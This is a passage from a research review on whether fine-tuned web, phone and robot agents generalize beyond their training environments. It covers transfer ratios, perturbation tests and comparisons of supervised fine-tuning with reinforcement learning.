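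Still, without the ordering tasks the gain on WorkArena L1 would be 10.4 points, about the same as on WebArena. The results on the longer ServiceNow tasks are harder to interpret. The 9B model completed 18 of 185, up from 4. Nearly all the improvement came from a category that combines filtering with other work, although basic filtering hadn't improved.

These gains are larger than one might expect from a shift to new websites. The transfer ratios for unseen apps in AndroidWorld and unseen programs in CUA-Universe were only 0.38 and 0.20, even though the AndroidWorld agent was tested on the same benchmark it was trained on. Other differences between studies can evidently outweigh whatever an agent loses by moving to a new benchmark.

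### Why the two ratios are so far apart

Much of the difference between the ratios comes from the denominator, which is the gain in the training environments. Lù and Reddy's 9B model gained 10.5 points there, and Xi and colleagues' 7B model gained 41.5, about 4 times as much. In unseen environments, the 9B model gained 9.2 points and the 7B model gained 3.4, a factor of about 2.7. If the 9B model had gained 41.5 points on WebArena and the same 9.2 points elsewhere, its ratio would have been 0.22.

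Xi and colleagues' environments are small enough for a 7B model to nearly master, and it scored above 80 in four of the five after training in them. WebArena is much harder. Even Gemini 3 Pro, whose actions the web model was imitating, completed only 51.2% of the tasks. The base models had similar room for improvement in the *unseen* tests, so a lack of room there doesn't explain the low ratio. On average, the 7B model started 63 points short of a perfect score and the web model 68.

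That leaves a difference of about 6 points in how much carried over. Any explanation is tentative because the studies also used different base models and kinds of training, and researchers disagree about the effects of SFT and RL.

A shared set of actions is probably a large part of the answer. Lù and Reddy ran all five benchmarks through BrowserGym, software that presents every web page as a screenshot plus a text outline in which each button or field has an ID. The agent acts by naming an ID, as in "click element 42" or "fill element 17 with this text". Clicking and filling make up 89% of the actions in the training data, and they work the same way in ServiceNow as in WebArena. On the scale of novelty for phone agents, this is closer to a new app than to a new environment. A model that moves from BabyAI to WebShop, by contrast, has to use different commands in a different kind of world.

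The 2B model's large improvement on MiniWoB suggests the same thing. Many MiniWoB tasks require only a click or a few typed words, so a base model that completes just 11.8% of them is probably struggling with the interface as much as with the tasks. But a shared command doesn't guarantee transfer, as the weak result from WebShop to SearchQA shows. Neither study varied the action format while holding everything else fixed. Renaming BrowserGym's commands for the test would be a simple way to do this.

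Lù and Reddy favor a different explanation, that six varied websites cover the basic operations of the web, such as filling in forms, searching and reading tables. They suggest that the fictional users may add more useful variety than more websites would. Their experiments don't test either idea, because they never varied the number of websites or removed the fictional users from the training data.

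Xi and colleagues' results offer a partial test of variety, because they also trained the 7B model in two environments, one after the other, for all 20 ordered pairs. Scores in the three remaining environments rose by an average of 3.8 points, compared with 3.4 after training in one environment, so doubling the number of environments made little difference on average. The order and choice of environments mattered far more. Training in ALFWorld and then SearchQA raised scores elsewhere by an average of 15.1 points, while training in ALFWorld and then WebShop lowered them by 4.9. Yan and colleagues' phone agents did benefit from more varied apps, but their actions stayed the same. Variety may help mainly when the new examples share an interface with the test.

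The kind of variety may matter as well. Liu and colleagues found that training in environments with longer observations and longer tasks tended to hurt performance in other environments less. Resemblance to the test environment mattered less. SciWorld is in effect a harder ALFWorld set in a laboratory, yet training on the abstract box puzzle prepared agents for it better than training on ALFWorld did.

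With only four environments, the pattern could easily be a coincidence, so they ran an experiment to test part of it. In half the training attempts, they added irrelevant text to what the agent saw, such as a remark that the wall is blue or a description of a monitor showing a shopping page. This raised the average success rate in unseen environments by between 1 and 5 points in all six comparisons, but never restored it to its level before training. Web pages already contain a lot of irrelevant text, which could be one reason that training on them transfers well.

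Lù and Reddy's model also had a strong teacher, Gemini 3 Pro, while Xi and colleagues' models learned only from their own attempts. Gemini 3 Pro completes 79.7% of WorkArena L1 tasks, so its methods evidently work in ServiceNow, and a model that learns them on other websites should do better in ServiceNow too. Rewards from WebShop show only what works in WebShop.

The choice of teacher matters for success on familiar websites. An 8B model completed 36.2% of WebArena's tasks when trained on Gemini 3 Pro's trajectories, and 24.9% when trained on those of the weaker Gemini 3 Flash. Removing the written reasoning from the 9B model's training data lowered its score by 7.9 points, and leaving in the failed trajectories lowered it by 4.5. Lù and Reddy measured these effects only on WebArena, so the experiments help explain the 10.5-point gain but not why so much of it carried over to unseen environments.

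### Curing bad habits

The fine-tuned web model may also have transferred well because it stopped making mistakes that would hurt an agent in any environment. Lù and Reddy give an example from each of the five benchmarks. On a ServiceNow task to order laptops, the base model found the right page but looped for 15 actions without placing the order. The fine-tuned model placed the order in five actions. On MiniWoB, the base model clicked the same time field for ten actions. On a forum task that only required leaving a comment, the base model went to the login page and got stuck there.

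If fine-tuning stops an agent from wandering or repeating itself, the agent will do better in many environments without learning anything about how they work. Such gains would be real transfer and valuable to users, but they would be a poor guide to how much fine-tuning helps a base model that already behaves sensibly. If this explains the gains, stronger base models should benefit less.

The examples can't show how much of the gain comes from this, because Lù and Reddy chose cases in which the base model failed and the fine-tuned one succeeded. Counting loops across all the test attempts would be more informative, and they could use the automatic judge that already checks the training trajectories for looping.

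Xi and colleagues classified errors and found that some persist after training or reappear in new environments. In WebShop, contradictions such as forgetting earlier results or repeating completed steps accounted for 4.3% of errors among models trained in WebShop and 21.9% among models trained in other environments. In SearchQA, a model trained in ALFWorld kept issuing nearly identical searches, whereas the model trained in SearchQA made its queries more specific until it found the answer.

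### From a simulated phone to a real one

A phone experiment provides a clearer case of an agent escaping a loop. In *MobileGym*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a simulated phone that runs in a web browser, with imitations of 12 popular apps, such as WeChat, Spotify and Reddit, and 16 system apps. They used RL to train a 4B multimodal model in this simulator, then tested it on a physical phone. One task was to publish a post in a Reddit community that requires a topic label. The base model clicked the greyed-out "Post" button until it reached the 60-step limit. The trained model clicked it twice, detected an asterisk beside the label field, chose a label and published the post. This requirement had not appeared during training.

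Training raised success on the simulator's 256 test tasks from 9.4% to 22.2%, a gain of 12.8 points. According to the paper's abstract, 95.1% of the simulated gain carried over to a physical phone on 59 tasks. Wu and colleagues chose those tasks by running both models four times on every test task in the simulator and sorting the tasks by the results.

| Simulator successes out of 4 | Test tasks | Tried on the phone |
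|---|---|---|
| Base 0–1, trained 3–4 | 26 | Included in the 59 where feasible |
| Both 3–4 | 21 | Included in the 59 where feasible |
| Other combinations | 20 | Included in the 59 where feasible |
| Both 0–1 | 189 | 15 chosen at random, reported separately |
| Base 3–4, trained 0–1 | 0 | None |

Eight of the first 67 tasks were impossible to reproduce safely or faithfully on the phone, which left 59. On those, success rose 42.8 points in the simulator, from 33.9% to 76.7%, and 40.7 points on the phone, from 32.2% to 72.9%. The gain on the phone was 95.1% of the gain in the simulator.

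The selection makes the gain look much larger. The 40.7-point rise was measured on tasks that at least one of the models had already completed in the simulator, and such tasks make up about a quarter of the test set. Neither model completed any of the 15 other tasks tried on the phone. If both models would fail all 189 of the other tasks, and the eight excluded tasks resemble the 59, the gain across the whole test set would be about 10.7 points on the phone, or 83% of the simulated 12.8. This estimate is rough because a model with a true success rate well over 10% on the other tasks could still fail all 15.

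However, the selection doesn't obviously inflate the 95.1%. Choosing tasks partly because the trained model happened to do well on them in the simulator tends to exaggerate the simulated gain, which makes the share retained on the phone look smaller. A difference in answer format also makes that share look smaller. In the simulator, agents had to enter answers to questions in a special form, but on the phone they could answer in ordinary text, which mostly helped the base model. On 12 such tasks, the base model's success rate was 2.1% in the simulator and 25.0% on the phone.

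Chance is a more serious problem. The trained model completed 43 of the 59 tasks on the phone and the base model completed 19, with one attempt per task, so a different result on a single task would change the 95.1% by 4 percentage points. Wu and colleagues call the experiment an existence proof rather than a comprehensive study.

The phone was also only mildly unfamiliar to the agent. Its apps had different data, slightly different layouts and occasional surprises such as the Reddit label, but they were the apps that the simulator imitates, and the agent operated them with the same taps and swipes. The result is good evidence that practice on a careful imitation can prepare an agent for the original. It provides no evidence about other apps, because all 59 tasks used apps with a simulated counterpart.

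## Tests that alter familiar tasks

A new environment differs from the training data in many ways, so when an agent fails there, we can rarely tell which difference caused the failure. Another kind of test changes one thing about a task the agent can already do.

In the contact task, a researcher could move the plus button to another corner or ask the agent to fill in the form without saving it. These changes alter the correct actions, so an agent that acts as before is repeating actions it learned in training. The researcher could instead change the color theme or write "add a contact" in place of "create a contact". The correct actions stay the same, so an agent that fails was relying on a detail that shouldn't matter.

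Passing a test with an irrelevant change, such as a reworded instruction, is weak evidence of transfer on its own, because an agent that never reads the instruction can still pass. It is good evidence only if the same agent also changes its behavior when the goal or the layout changes.

### Rewording the commands of a text environment

In *AgentRefine*, Fu, He and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on text-only agents, so their results don't cover agents that read screenshots. They trained Llama 3 8B on Agent-FLAN, an earlier set of 34,440 training examples for agents, 672 of which came from ALFWorld, the household-chores environment. They then reworded ALFWorld's commands in four ways and adjusted the environment to accept the new versions. "Go to" became "move to", "clean the mug *with* the sink" became "clean the mug *using* the sink", "take the mug from the shelf" became "from the shelf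 take the mug", and "drawer 1" became "drawer1".

| Model | ALFWorld | ALFWorld, reworded (average of four) | Four other environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.4% | 20.9% | 22.7% |
| Trained on Agent-FLAN | 67.2% | 38.2% | 12.0% |
| Trained on AgentRefine | 44.8% | 50.4% | 23.7% |

Changing "with" to "using" in three commands cut the Agent-FLAN model's success rate from 67.2% to 21.6%. The success rate of a model trained on AgentGym, another dataset that includes ALFWorld, fell from 61.9% to an average of 37.5%. The ordinary Llama model's success rate barely changed, which suggests that the new wording isn't harder in itself.

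The Agent-FLAN model also did badly in the four other environments: BabyAI, SciWorld, a set of planning puzzles and a set of text adventures. In one SciWorld task, the goal stated that the fork was in the bedroom, but the model searched the kitchen and named drawers and countertops that exist only in ALFWorld. The table doesn't prove that the training made the model worse, though, because Fu and colleagues started from a version of Llama 3 that lacked the Instruct version's extensive further training.

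The improvement in ALFWorld also went beyond memorized wording. A model retrained without the 672 ALFWorld examples completed only 1.5% of the original tasks. Assuming that model would do no better with the reworded commands, 56% of the gain from those examples remained when the commands were reworded.

As a remedy, Fu and colleagues propose training on mistakes and their corrections. GPT-4o generated an environment and a task, then wrote the parts of both the game master and the player, as in a tabletop role-playing game. The player made errors, got feedback and tried something else. They trained the model to imitate the corrections but not the errors. Its success rate rose slightly when the commands changed, and they conclude that it had learned to make decisions rather than to memorize.

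This comparison is unfair to Agent-FLAN because the AgentRefine data contains nothing from ALFWorld, so the AgentRefine model had not been trained on the original wording. The corrections in that data don't seem to explain the difference. In a smaller experiment with 8,000 examples, the average on reworded tasks was 48.5% with corrections and 48.7% without them. The corrections did help in the four other environments, raising success from 16.3% to 22.2%. A better test of the remedy would add ALFWorld examples to the AgentRefine data and then reword the commands.

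### Hiding and magnifying the target on a screen

Tests of multimodal agents can alter the screen as well as the text. *Agent-ScanKit* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) first tested 18 agents on five datasets of recorded tasks from phones, websites and desktop computers. The agents did best on datasets that probably resemble their training data. For example, UI-TARS-2B-SFT got 87.6% of steps right on AndroidControl when it received an instruction for each step, but 55.0% on GUI-Odyssey, whose tasks span several apps. It completed 49% of the AndroidControl tasks and none of the GUI-Odyssey tasks, though the GUI-Odyssey tasks are more than twice as long, so errors have more chances to accumulate.

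To separate memory from reasoning, the researchers took steps that an agent had gotten right and altered the screen image it received. In one test they covered the target with a black square 50 pixels wide, and in another they erased it and filled the gap from the surrounding pixels. If the agent still clicked in the same place, they counted that as memory. In a third test, they cut out the quarter of the screen that contained the target and enlarged it to full size. This moved the target but kept it visible, so they counted finding it as reasoning.

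| Agent | Same click with target covered | Same click after enlargement | Correct after enlargement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Genesis-7B | 94.4% | 86.0% | 1.2% |
| Aguvis-7B | 99.5% | 0.7% | 53.0% |
| UI-TARS-SFT-7B | 69.7% | 1.4% | 63.5% |
| OS-Atlas-Pro-7B | 45.3% | 0.7% | 59.5% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 49.0% | 0.4% | 61.1% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that memory often outweighs reasoning in these agents. Tests that cover the target are poor evidence for this, because a person told to tap "Save" might well tap a black square where the button should be.

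The enlarged screens are more informative. OS-Genesis-7B clicked in the same spot as before 86.0% of the time, although the target had moved, which is clear replay. The other four models almost never did this, and they found the target in more than half the cases, on screens that had lost three quarters of their context. Aguvis-7B best shows why the first test misleads, because it clicked on nearly every covered target and still moved its click when the target moved.

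The fine-tuning must account for much of this difference, because OS-Genesis-7B, Aguvis-7B, UI-TARS-SFT-7B and OS-Atlas-Pro-7B all started from the same base model, Qwen2-VL-7B. Only OS-Genesis-7B skipped an extra pre-training stage before SFT. That stage usually teaches a model to perceive interfaces, so skipping it may explain the replay, but the agents' training data also differed in other ways.

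The text tests are harder to interpret. On steps that required typing or opening an app, the researchers replaced the step's instruction with "Click the Amazon APP". An agent that follows instructions should then do much worse. GUI-Owl-7B's accuracy fell by 97.7 points, while Aguvis-7B's fell by only 6.6. Cheng and colleagues attribute small drops like this to visual memory. But to count as correct, Aguvis-7B had to produce the exact text, which a screenshot rarely contains, so it most likely took the text from the user's overall goal. Ignoring a step that contradicts that goal isn't obviously a mistake. Deleting only the first word of the instruction did expose a real weakness in GUI-Owl-7B. It still chose the right type of action in most cases, but its accuracy on the whole step fell by 57.7 points.

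The structural tests removed either the screen or the instruction. With only the instruction, UI-TARS-1.5-7B chose to wait in 97.8% of the cases where waiting was correct, which isn't surprising if the instruction was to wait. More worryingly, with only the screen and no description of the task, it declared the task finished in 73.2% of the cases where that was correct. But all of these cases were final steps, so an agent that gives up whenever it lacks an instruction would also score well.

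Recorded screenshots can't show whether an agent would notice its mistake and recover. Liu, Da and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidReality*, tested eight phone agents live on the AndroidWorld tasks, with and without a change such as a larger font, a rotated screen, a pop-up or a tap that the phone ignores. The changes lowered every agent's success rate, by 13 to 36 points. Changes to the display lowered success most consistently. Agents often tapped where a button would be in the usual layout, missed, and tapped the same place again. Ignored taps lowered success the least, because an agent that repeats its tap will get past them.

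### Robots that score above 90%

The largest drops in performance occur in robot control. Vision-language-action models take camera images and an instruction and return movements for a robot arm. Researchers commonly fine-tune and test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket". Several models score above 90%, but Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the training tasks with the objects shifted almost imperceptibly.

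They built a version that changes the objects' appearance, the wording of the instruction, the surroundings, the objects' positions, or the task itself. Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, collected the published results and added their own model:

| Model | Appearance | Wording | Surroundings | Positions | Task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 93% | 97% | 68% | 0% | 0% | 52% |
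| π0 | 91% | 91% | 39% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| π0.5 | 96% | 96% | 53% | 21% | 1% | 53% |
| RageVLA | 72% | 93% | 86% | 59% | 52% | 72% |

OpenVLA succeeds almost always when the old movements still work and never when they don't, so its average of 52% is a misleading measure of robustness. Singh and Kanjilal note that a model that replays its training will score highly on tests with new appearances or new wording, which raises its average. π0.5 has nearly the same average but sometimes succeeds when objects are moved.

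*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on seven kinds of change. Success rates fell most when the camera was moved or the arm started in a different pose. π0 fell from 94.2% to 15.8% with a moved camera and 6.6% with a different starting pose, but stayed between 78% and 80% when the lighting or background changed or the image became noisy. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, fell less, from 97.1% to 59.7% and 37.2% in the same two tests. It has a second camera on the robot's wrist, and a version without that camera fell to 16.8% when the main camera moved.

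In the layout tests, adding unfamiliar objects to the scene hardly affected five of the models, but moving the target greatly reduced their success. These models can evidently ignore clutter, but they depend on the target being roughly where it was in training. They do use camera input, because success fell to almost zero when Fei and colleagues blacked out every camera.

### Whether the robots follow instructions

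Zhou and colleagues gave a model the instruction "fdsgfdsgsd", and it put the salad dressing in the basket as usual. When they removed the salad dressing, it grasped at the air where the bottle normally stood. These examples are weak evidence because the model cannot refuse or ask a question, and there is no correct movement to compare with its own.

Removing the instruction altogether is more informative. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) found that, in the part of LIBERO that varies the object, OpenVLA-OFT completed 98.2% of attempts without instructions and 98.4% with them. In the part that varies only the goal, its success rate fell from 97.9% with instructions to 10.0% without them. That part has ten tasks in one fixed scene, so doing the same task every time would also yield 10%.

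So the model does use the instruction when nothing else reveals the task. Elsewhere in LIBERO the scene gives the task away, and training never penalized the model for ignoring the words. (Fei and colleagues ran a similar test and also found almost no loss on the object tasks, but they report a large loss only on LIBERO's longest tasks, where Fang and colleagues measured 85.0% without instructions. The two results conflict.)

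The best test is to give the model a different task in a familiar scene. Fei and colleagues asked for the butter in a scene where the training instruction had always been to pick up the alphabet soup, and the robot still picked up the soup. Success fell almost to zero across such changes. Fang and colleagues set 50 new tasks in LIBERO's scenes and counted how often each model did the old task instead. OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 0.4% of attempts and the old one in 78.6%. π0.5, the best of the three models, completed the new task in 13.2% of attempts and the old one in 60.9%.

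A low success rate alone could mean that the new tasks were too difficult, but a model that does the old task well when asked for another is replaying what it learned in training. Both difficulty and replay contribute to the failures. When Fang and colleagues removed the old target from the scenes in one group of tasks, average success on the new task doubled, from 20% to 40%. The old target's presence had greatly reduced success, but most attempts still failed without it.

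The near-zero scores for new tasks in LIBERO-PRO are less reliable. Singh and Kanjilal found that the benchmark's software reads the instruction from the name of the task file, which doesn't change when the task does. The usual scripts therefore give the robot the old instruction but check for the new goal. In an independent test that supplied the new instruction, π0.5 succeeded 26% of the time rather than 1%. It isn't known which published scores have this problem. The mismatch can't explain the failures with moved objects, where the instruction stays the same.

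### Training on rearranged demonstrations

If models replay because every demonstration has the same layout, more varied demonstrations should help. Singh and Kanjilal started from LIBERO's human demonstrations, 50 for each of 130 tasks, and cut each one into phases such as approaching, grasping and placing. They then moved and rotated the objects at random and moved the recorded path of the gripper with them:

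$$\tilde{T}_{\text{gripper}} = \tilde{T}_{\text{object}} \, T_{\text{object}}^{-1} \, T_{\text{gripper}}$$

Each $T$ is a position and orientation in the room, and the tilde marks the new scene. The formula preserves the gripper's motion relative to the object, so a grasp that worked at the left of the table should work at the right. They ran each new trajectory in the simulator and kept only those that completed the task, leaving 132,610 for training. They also moved tasks to other rooms and tables and reworded the instructions.

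The model has 0.21 billion parameters, compared with 3.3 billion for π0.5. It receives encodings of the images and the instruction, along with a list of the objects and their positions, which a separate vision component produces. When the target stood 28 cm from its usual place along one axis of the table, the model succeeded in 86.5% of attempts and π0.5 in 10.5%.

Singh and Kanjilal confirmed that the model uses object positions by shuffling the positions in the object list and leaving the camera images unchanged. Success in the original layouts fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, even though replaying a training path would have worked there. The researchers didn't test the rearranged demonstrations and the object list separately, so it's unclear how much each contributed to the improvement.

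Whether this counts as general skill or training for the new test depends on how broadly one defines general skill. Singh and Kanjilal took no layouts from LIBERO-PRO, and a model that can pick up a bottle anywhere within reach has learned more than one that can pick it up from only one spot. But they trained the model on random positions and tested it on changed positions. They did not vary the objects' appearance in training, and when the test changed their appearance, the model scored 72%, compared with 96% for π0.5. On new tasks, the model outperformed π0.5 given the correct instructions only on the object tasks (96% to 10%) and the longest tasks (42% to 18%), and it was slightly behind in the other two groups.

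Fei and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 altered demonstrations covering six of their seven kinds of change, with settings that differed from those in the test. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Success with a different starting pose, which they had left out of training, rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Some robustness carried over to the untrained change, but most of the improvement was on the kinds of change used in training. A benchmark of altered tasks loses much of its value as a test of generalization once developers train on the same kinds of change, and it then needs to add a kind that nobody has trained on.

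### When the altered task is harder

A change can also make a task harder for any agent, or even impossible. At a displacement of 35 cm along one axis of the table, RageVLA's success rate fell to 44.5%, partly because the object started beyond the robot's reach in half of the attempts. The model succeeded in 83.0% of the rest. Singh and Kanjilal could identify the impossible attempts from the geometry of the scene, but such attempts are much harder to identify on a phone or a website.

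*ENVS* (2026) introduces OSWorld-Noisy, which adds interruptions to OSWorld's desktop tasks by simulating a second user. The simulated user may not type or click in windows it didn't open, may not touch files that the success check uses, and may only cause disruptions that an agent can undo in a few ordinary actions. These rules keep every task solvable, but the interruptions can still make a task harder. Closing a notification takes a step, and an agent near its step limit may fail just because of that extra step.

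Running the same agent on the unaltered tasks, in the same software, shows how much success it lost. To tell whether a competent agent would have lost as much, a person or a strong model has to attempt the altered tasks too. In *RealGUINoise* (2026), visual noise reduced the success of a computer-use agent built on Claude by only 6.6%, and that of another agent, AppAgent, by 62.5%. The noise evidently left most of the tasks doable. AppAgent's larger loss could still come from its design rather than its training, since it relies partly on a structured description of the screen, which may not match the screen once noise is added.

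## Experiments comparing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning

SFT may be why the robots repeated old movements, since they had learned those movements by imitating demonstrations. But the web agent that Lù and Reddy trained with SFT carried most of its improvement over to other benchmarks, while the agents that Xi and colleagues trained with RL carried over very little. Those two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the training method. Controlled comparisons can isolate it, and researchers have mostly run them on small puzzles, where they can train the same model with each method and change a single rule in the test.

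### A card game and a walk through the city

The best-known comparison is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which trained and tested an 11-billion-parameter multimodal Llama model on two tasks. One is a card game in which the model gets four playing cards and must write an equation that uses each card's number once and equals 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt gives the new values.

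In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through the streets of a real city and has to recognize landmarks along the way. During training it turns by naming a compass direction, such as "northeast", and during testing by naming a relative direction, such as "slightly right". Both tasks come in text and image versions. Chu and colleagues also ran tests that kept the rules the same and changed only the images. They trained on black card suits and tested on red ones, and trained on routes in New York and tested on routes in other cities.

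They first trained the model with some supervised fine-tuning, then continued from that checkpoint with either more supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each.

| Change in the test | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
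| Navigation as text, new directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation with images, new directions | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards as images, red suits | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation with images, other cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

SFT lowered all six scores, while RL raised them. The rows on new directions count single steps, so success on whole routes would be lower. SFT cut one score from 80.8% to 1.3%. A model that had just become bad at navigation would still guess the right turn fairly often, so a score this close to zero suggests that the model was still answering with compass directions.

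RL's gains under the new card values are only 3 to 4 points, and the model still failed about 85% of the time. The percentages for other cities correspond to 3, 2 and 14 routes out of 18. If the test had only 18 routes, RL's gain is still large, but the drop after SFT is a single route.

Part of RL's gain in the card game also came from letting the model revise its answers after a checking program reported what was wrong. When Chu and colleagues allowed only one attempt, RL raised the score under the new values by 0.48 points, compared with 5.99 points with ten attempts. Some of what carried over was probably the ability to correct a rejected answer, which is useful but different from better arithmetic.

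RL also depended on SFT. Without SFT, every RL run on the card game failed because the original model wrote long, rambling responses that earned no usable reward. RL also failed when it started from a checkpoint with too much SFT, and that model kept applying the old card values.

### Old answers to new instructions

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, argue that SFT's poor generalization comes from the training data. They trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on text versions of the card game and of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The Sokoban training data always used the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", but the test prompts renamed them, for example to 1, 2, 3 and 4. After SFT, both models solved more than 90% of the puzzles with the original commands and none with the renamed ones.

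To find out why, Lin and colleagues built a fake version of the test. The prompt still tells the model to answer with numbers, but the software accepts only the old words, so a model can succeed only by ignoring that instruction. Qwen solved 93% of these puzzles and Llama 90%. Both could still solve Sokoban, but they had learned to disregard the part of the prompt that never changed in training.

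This explanation also fits Llama's results in the card game, where it scored 68% in the fake version and 0% when the face cards counted as 5 or 7. But it doesn't fit the results for Qwen, which scored 1% in the fake version and about 24% in the real one.

Lin and colleagues tried two changes to the SFT data. One was to vary the prompts, by giving the four Sokoban commands random new names in every example and the face cards a range of values. The other was to add reasoning traces, in which the model works through the problem in writing before it answers. These are Qwen's results:

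| Training | Sokoban, familiar | Sokoban, renamed commands | Fake Sokoban | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, values 11 to 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 93% | 19% | 6% |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91% | 88% | 0% | 9% | 7% |
| SFT, reasoning traces | 100% | 58% | 3% | 28% | 86% |
| SFT, both | 100% | 98% | 0% | 40% | 89% |
| RL | 90% | 67% | 0% | 10% | 80% |

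Varied prompts almost completely solved the problem of renamed commands. Lin and colleagues write that varied prompts also resolve the failures that Chu and colleagues reported, but the last column contradicts this, because varied prompts raised the score only from 6% to 7% with the same card values as the original test. They worked well when the face cards counted as 5 or 7 because the model had practiced arithmetic with those numbers, but it had never practiced with numbers above 10. Reasoning traces improved performance on those larger numbers, even with a fixed prompt.

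Lin and colleagues generated the traces with a Qwen3-8B model that they had first trained with RL on the same tasks, and they kept only its correct answers. The experiment therefore shows that SFT can pass on a method that RL helped to produce, but not whether SFT would have done as well without any RL. The RL runs are also uneven. Llama reached only 43% on familiar Sokoban puzzles after RL, so its poor results on unfamiliar ones are weak evidence of how well RL generalizes. Varied prompts might have helped RL as much as they helped SFT, but the researchers report no RL run with them.

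### When to stop

Another explanation is that the SFT in these comparisons went on too long. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the card game and the navigation task, added a problem about matrices, and tested the models at many points during SFT instead of only at the end.

In the card game, Llama had learned the answer format by checkpoint 50. Its accuracy under the new card values kept rising until about checkpoint 140, then declined for the rest of training. The usual measurements did not show this decline, because accuracy under the familiar values and the model's fit to held-out problems of the familiar kind both kept improving.

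Jin and colleagues then started RL from different checkpoints. RL restored some of the lost accuracy when it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200, but not outside that range, apparently because RL needs a mixture of successes and failures. A phone agent learns nothing from eight failed attempts at the contact task for the same reason. Within the useful range, the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of the familiar problems. Even there, RL generally failed to beat the best early SFT checkpoint, which suggests that it mostly restores lost accuracy.

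The comparison somewhat favors SFT because the best test score among many checkpoints is partly luck, and a developer without such a test wouldn't know when to stop training. A phone-agent developer could avoid both problems by holding out some apps for choosing the checkpoint and others for the final test.

The pattern was milder when Jin and colleagues trained two Qwen models on general mathematical reasoning and tested them on six other benchmarks, which included science questions, instruction following and safety. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score peaked at 55.3% during SFT, fell to 51.1% by the end of SFT, and rose to 54.6% after RL. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the figures were 46.4%, 42.0% and 43.6%. RL recovered about 85% of the loss in the larger model and 36% in the smaller one. Although the larger model's average remained below its SFT peak, its scores on MMLU-Pro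 and SuperGPQA, two broad tests of knowledge and reasoning, were each more than 4 points higher after RL than at that peak.

Jin and colleagues explain the damage from long SFT by pointing to problems with several correct answers. For example, the cards 4, 6, 1 and 1 make 24 as either 4 × 6 × 1 × 1 or 4 × 6 + 1 − 1. If the training data contains only the first equation, SFT makes the second less likely, whereas RL rewards both. The same should apply to a phone agent that can reach a recipe by searching or scrolling, if every demonstration uses the search box.

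### Which examples the model learns from

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, attribute RL's advantage to an unintended side effect of how it calculates updates. The common form of RL that Gu and colleagues used needs both successes and failures on a task, so it learns only from tasks of medium difficulty, whereas SFT learns from the whole dataset.

To test whether the difficulty of training examples matters, Lu and colleagues had multimodal models attempt each example eight times, then sorted the examples into easy (all correct), hard (all wrong) and medium (the rest). The tasks were naming the object in a photograph and locating an object described by a phrase, neither of which involved an agent. They ran SFT separately on each group, using equal numbers of examples. Training on hard examples improved a 7-billion-parameter model by 7.1 points on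 familiar kinds of photographs but made it 14.1 points worse on drawings and other artistic versions of the same objects. Training on medium examples improved it by 7.3 points on the photographs and 1.4 points on the artistic versions.

In full training runs, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 57.6% on four unfamiliar test sets after ordinary SFT and 59.5% after RL. SFT on medium examples alone reached 60.4%, and SFT on easy and medium examples reached 61.1%. (The paper gives the last figure as 62.1%, but its four component scores average 61.1%.) Since adding the easy examples helped, the benefit seems to come from leaving out the hard ones, which made up only 13.5% of the data.

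Filtering doesn't always close the gap between SFT and RL. Most of these runs adjusted only a small set of added parameters. When Lu and colleagues trained all of a 3-billion-parameter model, its accuracy on the artistic images was 35.0% after SFT, 45.0% after SFT on medium examples, and 50.6% after RL. It is also unclear whether filtering suits agents. A photograph that a model always gets wrong may be ambiguous or mislabeled, but a phone task that it always fails may be one it needs a demonstration for.

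Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, found a different imbalance, in the amount of text used for training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of task, including science and planning. RL raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT did worse when it used one correct solution per problem, but the RL model learned from far more text because it generated eight attempts per problem.

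Hou and colleagues evened this out in stages. SFT on about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as RL had produced, came close to RL. Adding 98,000 incorrect attempts, to match RL's total, made the two about equal, perhaps because attempts with wrong answers can still contain many correct steps. SFT did better than RL when 90% of the data came from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger model. SFT also generalized better when the data excluded problems that the model never solved during RL, which agrees with Lu and colleagues.

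As in the work of Lin and colleagues, the best SFT data came mostly from a model that had already been through RL. Some of the differences may also have little to do with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options would score about 10%, the original model scored 9.2%, the RL model 45.7%, and a model trained with SFT on the larger model's solutions 1.1%. A score that far below chance suggests that the model gave answers in a format the scoring software could not read.

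### A theorem about coverage

Hou and colleagues suspected that larger datasets help because they contain more of the rare solution methods. They used a language model to label the methods in the training solutions and found 138, most of them rare. Models trained on more solutions per problem used the rare methods more often in the other tasks and solved more questions with them.

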